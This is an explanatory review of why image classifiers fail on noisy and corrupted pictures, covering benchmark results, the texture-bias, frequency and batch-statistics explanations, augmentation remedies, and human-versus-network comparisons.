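| Model | Type | Main extra training pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | LAION-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02-L | transformer | about 38 million public images | 90.1 | 66.8 |
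| ViT-H | transformer | LAION, with captions | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | convolutional | LAION, with captions | 88.6 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | transformer | full ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | transformer | LAION, with captions | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | convolutional | none | 82.3 | 33.2 |
| ResNet-50, newer training method | convolutional | none | 81.2 | 19.9 |
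| DenseNet-161 | convolutional | none | 77.3 | 20.0 |

Models with higher accuracy on clean images tend to have higher accuracy on LAION-C, but there are exceptions. With the newer training method, ResNet-50 scores 3.9 points higher than DenseNet-161 on clean images but no higher on distorted ones. The two ViT-B models have almost the same clean accuracy but differ by 10.7 points on LAION-C. The one trained on web images scores lower, though it also splits the image into larger patches, which may explain the gap.

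The table's closest to a fair comparison between a transformer and a convolutional network is ViT-H against ConvNeXt-XXL. Both learned from captioned LAION images, and they have the same accuracy on clean images. The transformer leads by 2.5 points on LAION-C, less than the 3 points that Li and colleagues regard as statistically significant for this test. It did better on the checkerboard (88.2 percent against 77.4) and worse on the mosaics (45.2 against 53.0). However, ViT-H had an additional round of training on a larger part of ImageNet, so the match is not exact. The comparison still gives little sign that a transformer's design alone makes it more robust. The large gap between recent transformers and old ResNets is probably due more to size and training data.

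The LAION-C results are also evidence against the idea that web-trained models have merely adapted to the damage in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues compared 40 models with at least 60 percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, where ResNet-50 gets 39. The models' rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about 83 percent of model pairs came out in the same order on both. Models that do well on familiar damage therefore tend to do well on unfamiliar damage too. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become substantially better at handling unexpected pictures.

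Classifiers still lose much of their accuracy on strange distortions. ViT-H correctly classifies 99.8 percent of the undistorted images when choosing among only 16 classes, but the distortions lower its accuracy by more than 42 points. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1 and 50.2 percent on a sample of LAION-C, below the best specialised classifiers. Both have since had several successors.

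It is less clear how much accuracy models still lose on ordinary pixel noise, because a single ImageNet-C score averages over all 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50, noise was the hardest of the four families of corruption. Its average error was 73.6 percent on noise, 65 percent on blur, and about 54 percent on both weather effects and digital corruptions. If noise is still the hardest, a recent model's accuracy on noisy images will be lower than its overall ImageNet-C score suggests.

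## Why does noise mislead accurate classifiers, and which remedies work?

Moderate pixel noise does not move the objects in a photograph or hide their outlines, yet ResNet-50 misclassified almost three quarters of the noisy images in ImageNet-C. Researchers have blamed reliance on texture, reliance on fine detail, stored averages that no longer fit the image, and class boundaries that run too close to ordinary pictures. Each explanation suggests a remedy, but a remedy can work without its explanation being correct, because new training images usually change several things about a network at once.

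### Texture and shape

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and cat fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal whether a network used the outline or the fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two cues with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made 1,280 pictures this way, including a cat with the skin of an elephant, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant". Ten people saw the same pictures for a fraction of a second each and chose among 16 categories such as "cat", "elephant" and "bottle".

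The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so a failure to recognise the originals does not explain the results. Another ten people still often named the shape even though Geirhos and colleagues had told them to ignore it and name the texture. The networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers filled one object's silhouette with another object's texture, so the exact percentages depend on the method used to make the pictures.

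Texture alone is enough for fairly high accuracy on ImageNet. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50, uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of a picture to each other, but its top-5 accuracy is 70.0 percent. If surface patterns already give the answer, training does little to make a network learn shapes, and noise damages surface patterns much more than outlines.

To remove texture as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a random painting, drawn from a collection of about 79,000. BagNet-9 reached only 10.0 percent top-5 accuracy on the repainted pictures even after training on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22 to 81 percent. The networks then took the ImageNet-C test:

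| ResNet-50 trained on | Clean top-1 error (%) | mCE | Corruption error, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 23.9 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Stylised images | 39.8 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| Both | 25.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 |
| Both, then ordinary images again | 23.3 | 73.8 | 75.9 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images lowered mean corruption error (mCE) by 7.4 points. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater reliance on shape, but their own results give reason for doubt. The network trained only on stylised images classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time, yet its mCE was slightly higher than that of the network trained only on ordinary images.

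The stylised network's high error on clean pictures explains part of this. When we convert the corruption errors back into ordinary error rates, we find that Gaussian noise raised its error from 39.8 to about 63 percent, and the ordinary network's from 23.9 to about 71 percent. The stylised network therefore named more of the noisy pictures correctly, despite being much worse on clean ones. It did worse than the ordinary network on blur, with a corruption error of 88.8 for defocus blur compared with 74.7, perhaps because training on paintings made it rely on sharp edges.

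A preference for shape is therefore associated with resistance to noise, but not to damage in general. Even for noise, the experiment cannot show that shape is the cause, since repainting a photograph also changes its colours, contrast and fine detail. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) adds to the doubt by reporting no gain in robustness from StyleAug, another method that changes the style of training images.

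### Broad patterns and fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves are broad and describe large features, such as a bright sky above a dark field, while high-frequency waves are a few pixels long and describe fur, grain and sharp edges. Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which adds equal energy on average at every frequency, obscures the fine detail first.

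Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how much networks can learn from low or high frequencies alone. When they removed all but the lowest frequencies from ImageNet pictures, only blobs of colour were left, but a network trained on them still had over 30 percent accuracy. Another network, trained on only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, had over 50 percent, although the pictures looked almost blank to a person. Fine detail therefore helps to predict the label, so ordinary training will use it.

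They then measured which frequencies ordinary networks depend on. For each pair of frequencies (*i*, *j*), one horizontal and one vertical, they added a single wave $U_{i,j}$ to the test images,

$$x' = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where *v* sets the strength of the wave and *r* is +1 or −1 at random. The error rates for all the waves form a map of the network's weak points. An ordinary ResNet-50 was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and a wave that left the object easy to recognise could push its accuracy below 30 percent.

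Adding Gaussian noise to the training images made ResNet-50 much less sensitive to high-frequency waves and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. The same trade appears in its accuracy on corrupted images. "Filtered input" in the table is a network with a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Filtered input | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
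| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 50.7 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 54.1 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 34.0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 56.6 |

Noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by almost 25 points and helped with two of the three blurs. Blur removes fine detail, so a network that has learned to do without it loses less accuracy. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad patterns of light and dark. The noise-trained network depends more on these patterns, and its accuracy on such images fell by about 9 points. The filter that removes the highest frequencies had much the same effect without noise in training, which supports this explanation. The opposite filter, which removes the lowest frequencies, raised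 accuracy in fog to 64.6 percent and lowered it under Gaussian noise to 39.8 percent.

In one experiment, training with low-frequency noise made a network worse at classifying foggy pictures, although it should have helped if noise training protects the frequencies that contain the noise. Yin and colleagues trained the network on small CIFAR-10 pictures with "fog noise", which had the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain so little there, but has no substitute for the low ones. Another reason may be that fog, unlike random noise, consistently lightens a picture and flattens its contrast.

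AutoAugment's image alterations, in the last column, were tuned for accuracy on clean images. The method still improved results on noise, fog and contrast together after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes. Varied alterations seem to at least partly avoid the trade-off between high and low frequencies.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's sensitivity to frequencies depends on its data set, training method and design. They added a term to the training loss that discourages sensitivity to chosen frequencies, and this improved accuracy on robustness tests.

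### Stored averages that no longer fit

A trained network with batch normalisation uses the means and variances it stored during training on clean photographs, and both are wrong for noisy images.

The edge filter (−1, 0, 1) gives 0 in an area of even brightness. If each pixel has independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the filter's output there becomes random, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because the variances of the two pixels add. At severity 5 in ImageNet-C, $\sigma = 0.38$, so the output's standard deviation is about 0.54 if we ignore clipping. The strongest possible edge gives 1. False edges therefore appear all over the filter's output map, and the spread of its values grows.

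Suppose the values in some map normally follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and noise doubles the spread. The network still divides by the old standard deviation of 1, so the next layer receives values twice as large as in training. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, the wider spread raises the average after the ReLU from about 0.4 to 0.8, and the error passes on to later layers.

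Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, left all the weights alone and recomputed only the means and variances on the corrupted images. This needs no labels. With few images the new estimates are unreliable, so they mixed them with the stored ones. If $\mu_s$ is the stored mean and $\mu_t$ the mean over *n* corrupted images, the network uses

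$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and the same rule for the variance. The number *N* says how many images the stored values should count for. With *N* = 16, a single corrupted image has a weight of 1/17, and eight images have a weight of one third.

| Corrupted images used | ResNet-50's mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| 1 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 |
| 50,000 | 62.2 |

Even one image helps, because each feature map has values at many positions and they all contribute to the estimate. Without the stored values, it took about eight images to do better than no correction, and 16 to 32 to get close to the full gain. Schneider and colleagues repeated the test on 25 networks and typically gained about 10 points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reached a similar result independently.

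The full correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 50.7 percent without changing any filters. The features the network needs must therefore still be detectable in many of the corrupted images. Lost texture or fine detail can explain only part of the problem, because rescaling would not recover features that were gone.

Re-estimating the networks' stored statistics also casts more doubt on the shape explanation. Stylised training lowers mCE by 7.4 points when the networks use their stored statistics, but by only 2.7 points, from 62.2 to 59.5, when both use re-estimated ones. Much of the benefit of stylised training may come from storing means and variances that suit a wider range of pictures.

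Re-estimation was tested on batches in which every image had the same corruption at the same severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions, it lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 percent to 60.9. The method suits a camera in a sandstorm or a microscope with a particular stain, but not a website that receives one blurred photo and then one noisy one. It might also work poorly for a camera that sees the same object for minutes, because the new averages would reflect the object as well as the noise.

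It also does not reduce errors that have other causes. ResNet-50's error on the clear photographs of ImageNet-A stayed above 99 percent, and there was no improvement on ImageNetV2. A network with extensive pretraining on Instagram pictures gained nothing on ImageNet-C, and a larger one got slightly worse, with its mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3. The pretraining had apparently already removed most of the mismatch.

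Batch normalisation seems to be at most part of the cause. Versions of ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues trained without it had an mCE of about 72, better than 76.7 but far from 62.2. Networks without stored averages probably suffer from the same shift, but have no simple place to correct it.

An mCE measured with re-estimation is not directly comparable with an ordinary one, because the network's predictions then also depend on other test images. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting both.

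### How close is the nearest mistake?

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each answer. Noise moves the point in a random direction, and the classifier makes a mistake if the point ends up in another region. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this geometric view to connect noise with adversarial examples.

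Assume that the boundary near a correctly classified photograph is flat and lies at distance *d*. Let *u* be the direction straight towards it, with length 1, and let $\delta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* in every coordinate. The noisy photograph crosses the boundary if $u^\top\delta$ is larger than *d*. This sum has mean 0 and variance $\sum_i u_i^2 s^2 = s^2$, because the squares of *u* add up to 1. The probability of a mistake is therefore

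$$P(\text{error}) = P\big(u^\top\delta > d\big) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

Suppose noise with *s* = 0.1 causes a mistake in 1 percent of noisy copies. Since $\Phi(-2.33) \approx 0.01$, the boundary is at

$$d = 2.33 \times 0.1 \approx 0.23.$$

The noise vector itself is much longer. Its expected squared length is $n s^2$, so its typical length is

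$$s\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 39.$$

The nearest misclassified image is thus about 170 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, although 99 percent of those copies are classified correctly. This is possible because a random vector in so many dimensions has almost all of its length in directions parallel to the boundary. An attacker who knows the direction *u* can move straight to the boundary. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, is about 0.0006 per value, or less than one sixth of a step on the 256-step scale of an image file.

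A small error rate in noise therefore implies that an adversarial example exists if the decision boundary is flat, so no strange folds or hidden pockets of errors are needed to explain one. Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused 1 percent errors and the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary.

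The prediction is rough for single pictures. When noise with *s* = 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, the classifier labeled 0.1 percent of them "miniature poodle", which implies a distance of 0.25 to that boundary. An attack aimed at "miniature poodle" succeeded at 0.19, but an attack that allowed any wrong class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

The formula also shows how quickly errors can grow with noise. With the boundary still at 0.23, the error rate is 1 percent at *s* = 0.1, 10 percent at 0.18 (severity 3) and 27 percent at 0.38 (severity 5). With a single flat boundary, the error rate cannot exceed 50 percent. ImageNet classifiers exceed that limit in heavy noise, which is not surprising because there are 999 wrong classes and the boundaries need not stay flat over such distances.

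The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the argument to boundaries of any shape. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ around an image causes errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies have a mistake within a distance of $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. Protecting noisy images against small attacks therefore requires a very low error rate in noise. To keep mistakes at least 1 away from a typical noisy copy at $s = 0.1$, the error rate would have to be no more than $\Phi(-10)$, which is less than one in $10^{22}$.

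The evidence is mixed on whether training against adversarial attacks also helps with corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it improved average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although accuracy under the heaviest contrast change fell from 86 to 55 percent. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found the opposite on ImageNet. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1 percent on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2 for the ordinary one. It had also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy, which probably explains much of the difference. The link between adversarial examples and Gaussian noise is solid, but it doesn't extend to fog or contrast changes, which move an image much further and in directions that are far from random.

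### Choosing the strength of the noise

The most obvious remedy is to add noise to the training images. Results before 2020 were discouraging, and a network trained on one kind of noise sometimes failed on another. Rusak and colleagues suspected that the strength of the noise was part of the reason. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and leaving the rest clean. Of the noise levels they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, which is stronger than the 0.38 of severity 5.

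This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.9. Because the test includes Gaussian noise, they also measured accuracy without the three noise corruptions. Accuracy on the other twelve still rose, from 42.3 to 47.1 percent. These figures imply an increase from about 27 to 59 percent on the three noise corruptions, so most of the total gain comes from noise.

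Training on noise drawn from the same five levels as the ImageNet-C test was less effective outside the noise family, with 45.2 percent accuracy on the twelve other corruptions.

Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on noisy images. It classified 57 percent of images correctly at the highest severity of Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but only 10 percent on the JPEG files that Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute, which have the same noise and light compression. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The network had learned to ignore one very specific kind of noise. Rusak and colleagues still saw large gains when they tested on the JPEG files, so noise training does not always fail in this way, but a score measured in memory can be far too high.

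They then replaced fixed noise with noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. In Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), the two networks take turns. The generator adjusts its noise to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on the result:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

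Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the generator's. The noise always has the same total length, so the generator cannot raise the classifier's loss by making the noise stronger. Unlike an ordinary attack, the generator does not take the photograph as input. In the basic version it uses only 1 × 1 filters, which keeps the noise independent from pixel to pixel. Some of the training noise comes from earlier stages of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to it. Leaving this noise out lowered ImageNet-C accuracy from 51.1 to 48.9 percent.

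To measure the effect, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each test image until the classifier failed. The table gives the median length of noise vector needed:

| ResNet-50 training | Gaussian noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 95.4 |

The formula $s\sqrt{n}$ converts the Gaussian figures to noise levels of roughly 0.10, 0.19 and 0.35, so ANT more than tripled the noise the classifier could tolerate. But on the twelve other corruptions, it did little better than training with plain Gaussian noise, with 47.7 percent against 47.1. A version with 3 × 3 filters, whose noise forms small blotches, did better on snow.

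Training with noise also gave some protection against attacks, as expected from the boundary argument. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, accuracy was 28.1 percent with Gaussian noise training and 18.1 percent without it.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

AugMix makes training images more varied without adding any noise or blur. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built it from simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it, or posterising it, which reduces the number of colour levels. Applying many such operations in a row soon makes a picture unrecognisable. AugMix keeps the chains short and blends their results:

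1. Make three copies of the photograph. Apply a chain of one to three random operations, each at a random strength, to every copy.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and average the copies pixel by pixel with these weights.
3. Draw a random number *m* between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.
4. Repeat all this to get a second altered version.
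5. Train the network to name the original correctly and to give similar probabilities for all three versions.

For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *m* is 0.4, the original makes up 40 percent of the final picture and the three altered copies make up 30, 18 and 12 percent. In one in ten pictures, *m* is above 0.9 and the change is barely visible.

The last step uses an extra term in the loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the network's probabilities for the three versions, and *M* their average. Then

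$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}\big[p_i\,\|\,M\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big[p\,\|\,M\big] = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{M_k}.$$

If the network splits its probability between "school bus" and one other class, and gives "school bus" 0.9 for all three versions, JS is 0. If it gives "school bus" 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, *M* is 0.7 for that class and JS is about 0.07. Training then makes the three predictions more similar.

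Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributed on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. An ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9 percent. Random chains alone lowered it to 17.0, blending them lowered it to 13.1, and the extra loss term lowered it to 11.2, so most of the benefit comes from variety.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 in its developers' test. Schneider and colleagues list 76.7 without AugMix and 65.3 with it. Both of their figures are 3 to 4 points lower, which suggests that much of the gap between the two baselines comes from the test procedure. AugMix lowers the error by 11 to 12 points in both sets of results.

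DeepAugment instead varies training images using a network that normally outputs a close copy of its input, such as one for compressing pictures or increasing their resolution. It randomly damages the network's weights, then passes the images through it. The output still shows the object, but with distortions that nobody designed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that this gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 60.4, and 53.6 in combination with AugMix.

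### Do these methods cost clean accuracy?

All the networks below are ResNet-50s. The last two columns come from Schneider and colleagues, except the mCE for Gaussian noise, which is an estimate based on accuracies that Rusak and colleagues published. ANT is the version with 3 × 3 filters.

| Training | Clean top-1 error (%) | mCE | mCE with re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
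| Ordinary and stylised images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| Gaussian noise, tuned | 24.1 | about 65 | |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 65.3 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 23.9 | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| ANT and stylised images | 25.9 | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |

Most remedies reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. Training on stylised images lowers it by 1.5 to 2 points, while tuned noise and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix each lower it by a fraction of a point. Used separately, AugMix and DeepAugment even reduced clean error. Part of AugMix's improvement may come from its long training of 180 passes through the data. Adversarial training is the exception, lowering clean accuracy by about 15 points.

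Re-estimating the statistics adds a further 7 to 14 points to every trained network in the table. AugMix beats ordinary training by 11.4 points without re-estimation and by 11.2 with it, so the two remedies appear to fix different problems. ANT's lead over ordinary training shrinks from 13.3 to 8.6 points with re-estimation, which suggests that ANT and re-estimation partly fix the same problem. Re-estimation does not reduce accuracy on clean images if the batches are large, and an operator can switch back to the stored values.

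A larger network still helps. ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a clean error of 20.1 percent and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 44.5, which falls to 38.0 when its batch normalization statistics are re-estimated on the corrupted images. Noisy Student had already reached a lower mCE of 28.3 in 2019.

### Do the training images merely resemble the test?

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* questions what such gains mean. Eric Mintun and his colleagues at Facebook devised a way to map image changes into a space where those with similar visual effects lie close together. For each corruption, they measured the distance to the nearest change that a training method produces. Networks tended to do better on a corruption when this distance was smaller. On new test corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, the advantage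 of recent methods shrank considerably. They concluded that augmentation may not help much beyond the existing benchmark.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues illustrates the point. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on nearly all the corruptions in the test except one and measured accuracy on the one left out:

| Corruption left out | Ordinary training (%) | Trained on the others (%) |
|---|---|---|
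| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |

Performance improved greatly on noise and blur, which closely resemble other corruptions, but hardly changed on fog and brightness, where there was also less room to improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation from AugMix that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast and brightness, to avoid training classifiers on the test's corruptions. None of the remaining operations adds noise, but AugMix still lowered ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise from 79 to 65. This is good evidence that its benefits extend beyond the corruptions it resembles. Rusak and colleagues point out that some overlap remains, because AugMix's posterising looks rather like the heavy JPEG compression in ImageNet-C.

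Rusak and colleagues also reported results without the noise corruptions, which is a fairer comparison for methods that train on noise. Training with tuned Gaussian noise gives higher accuracy than AugMix across all 15 corruptions (49.4 versus 48.3 percent), but lower accuracy on the 12 that are not noise (47.1 versus 50.4 percent).

Neither reply fully answers the objection, because removing identical operations leaves similar ones in place. The objection is strongest against claims of general robustness. If an engineer knows that a camera will produce sensor noise, training on similar noise is good preparation. The objection does not apply to re-estimating the statistics, which uses the actual damage rather than a guess about it.

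*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues instead that a good augmentation method must produce many images close to the original. This guides training towards a "flat minimum", a set of weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The paper compares five existing methods, including AugMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug, on corruptions, adversarial attacks and pictures from new sources such as drawings. Every method that produced images near the originals made classifiers more robust overall than ordinary training did. AugMix, which often leaves a picture almost unchanged, was among the best on small images, while StyleAug, which never produces a nearby image, brought no gain. Resemblance to ImageNet-C is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because ImageNet-C contains no attacks or drawings. But the five methods differ in many other ways, so a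 comparison this small cannot establish that closeness to the original is what matters.

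## How do people and classifiers compare on noisy and distorted images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich called classifiers "decidedly subhuman" in 2019, based on other groups' experiments in which people clearly outperformed networks on the same distorted pictures. In later experiments with newer models, the gap is smaller, and in some the best models outperform people. The models have improved, but the results also depend on how researchers set up the test, such as how long people could look at each picture.

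### Ten dog breeds under noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people and three networks (VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) to tell ten breeds of dog apart. The people first looked through 25 clean pictures of each breed and could look at them again during the test, which they took online without a time limit. Dodge and Karam excluded one person who scored 8 percent on clean pictures. The others averaged 92.9 percent on those pictures.

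In a trial run, people were still highly accurate at a noise level of 100 on the 256-step scale, slightly above the 97 that ImageNet-C uses for severity 5, so the researchers raised the maximum to 200. People did better than all three networks on both noisy and blurred pictures. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise. Under heavy distortion, networks trained only on clean pictures assigned almost every picture to one or two breeds.

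Dodge and Karam also fine-tuned the networks on noisy or blurred pictures. This helped, but the networks still did much worse than people. The fine-tuning used only 250 pictures, so the result is weak evidence of what more training on noise could achieve.

The scoring may also have favoured people. They saw the most distorted version of each picture first. If they answered correctly, they were credited with all the milder versions too, and if they were wrong, they saw the picture again later with less distortion. Someone guessing at random each time would therefore be scored as right on 41 percent of pictures at the mildest of the five levels ($1 - 0.9^5$). Extra attempts would not help a network that labels every noisy picture a basenji.

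Dodge and Karam's second study, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), used the same scoring, but people were still ahead at the strongest distortions, where extra attempts help least. Eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for a tenth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes. The eight categories were easy, such as flamingo and elephant, and people named 99.3 percent of the clean pictures correctly. Networks trained on clean pictures did far worse than people on distorted ones, while fine-tuned networks came close to people at most distortion levels. However, colour alone may be enough to recognise some of these animals.

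### Twelve distortions in 2018

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested a much wider range of distortions. They grouped some of the ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and collected 82,880 answers in a laboratory. Three to six people took part in the tests of each of twelve distortions. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of random noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category.

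For most distortions, the researchers raised the strength in seven or eight steps and plotted accuracy at each one. People did about as well as the three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on grey pictures and on pictures with reversed colours. They had a small lead at low contrast and a larger one under noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell more slowly for people than for the networks.

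The noise in this test was "uniform", meaning that the program added a random number between −*w* and *w* to each pixel, with every value in that range equally likely. Such noise has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{3}$. The program had also reduced the picture's contrast to 30 percent, which makes the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. At *w* = 0.2 the relative strength is

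$$\frac{0.2/\sqrt{3}}{0.3} \approx 0.38,$$

the same as Gaussian noise at severity 5 in ImageNet-C. The test continued up to *w* = 0.9.

Networks and people also failed in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly the answers were spread over the 16 categories, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of answers that went to category *k*. Equal shares give 4 bits, and always giving the same answer gives 0. People's answers stayed fairly even as the pictures got worse, but the networks increasingly favoured a few categories. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

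### Training on one noise and testing on another

The same researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. However, the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25 percent) on uniform noise, and vice versa. A network trained on every distortion except one of these two types of noise scored only 11 to 14 percent on the type left out, whereas a network trained on that type alone scored more than 70 percent.

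Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people. In 2018 this was only an informal impression, because nobody in the study had classified pictures with salt-and-pepper noise. In their later continuous-corruption study, Shen and colleagues tested people on uniform, Gaussian, shot and impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise and found no statistically significant difference between the four accuracy curves.

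Laugros and colleagues found in 2019 that training a network on one type of noise protected it against others, and Rusak and colleagues got similar benefits by tuning the noise level. The 2018 networks may have failed to generalize this way because they had trained on far heavier noise, with up to 95 percent of pixels turned black or white.

### Choices that can decide the result

| Study | People | Categories | Viewing time |
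|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam, dog breeds | 15, online | 10 | unlimited |
| Dodge and Karam, brief viewing | 8, laboratory | 8 | 0.1 seconds |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 3 to 6 per distortion, laboratory | 16 | 0.2 seconds |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | 7,718, online | 16 | 0.2 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 19, laboratory | 16 | 2.5 seconds |

All five studies use a short list of broad categories, because people need weeks of training to learn the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Mistaking one terrier for another then no longer counts as an error, which removes much of the networks' advantage on clean pictures.

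To test a network trained on 1,000 classes, researchers have to convert its output to the 16 categories. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding up the probabilities of the classes within each category. Suppose a network gives "pickup" 0.30 and three breeds of dog 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The most probable class is "pickup", but the most probable category is "dog", with 0.45. Adding favours categories with many classes, and ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities in each category instead.

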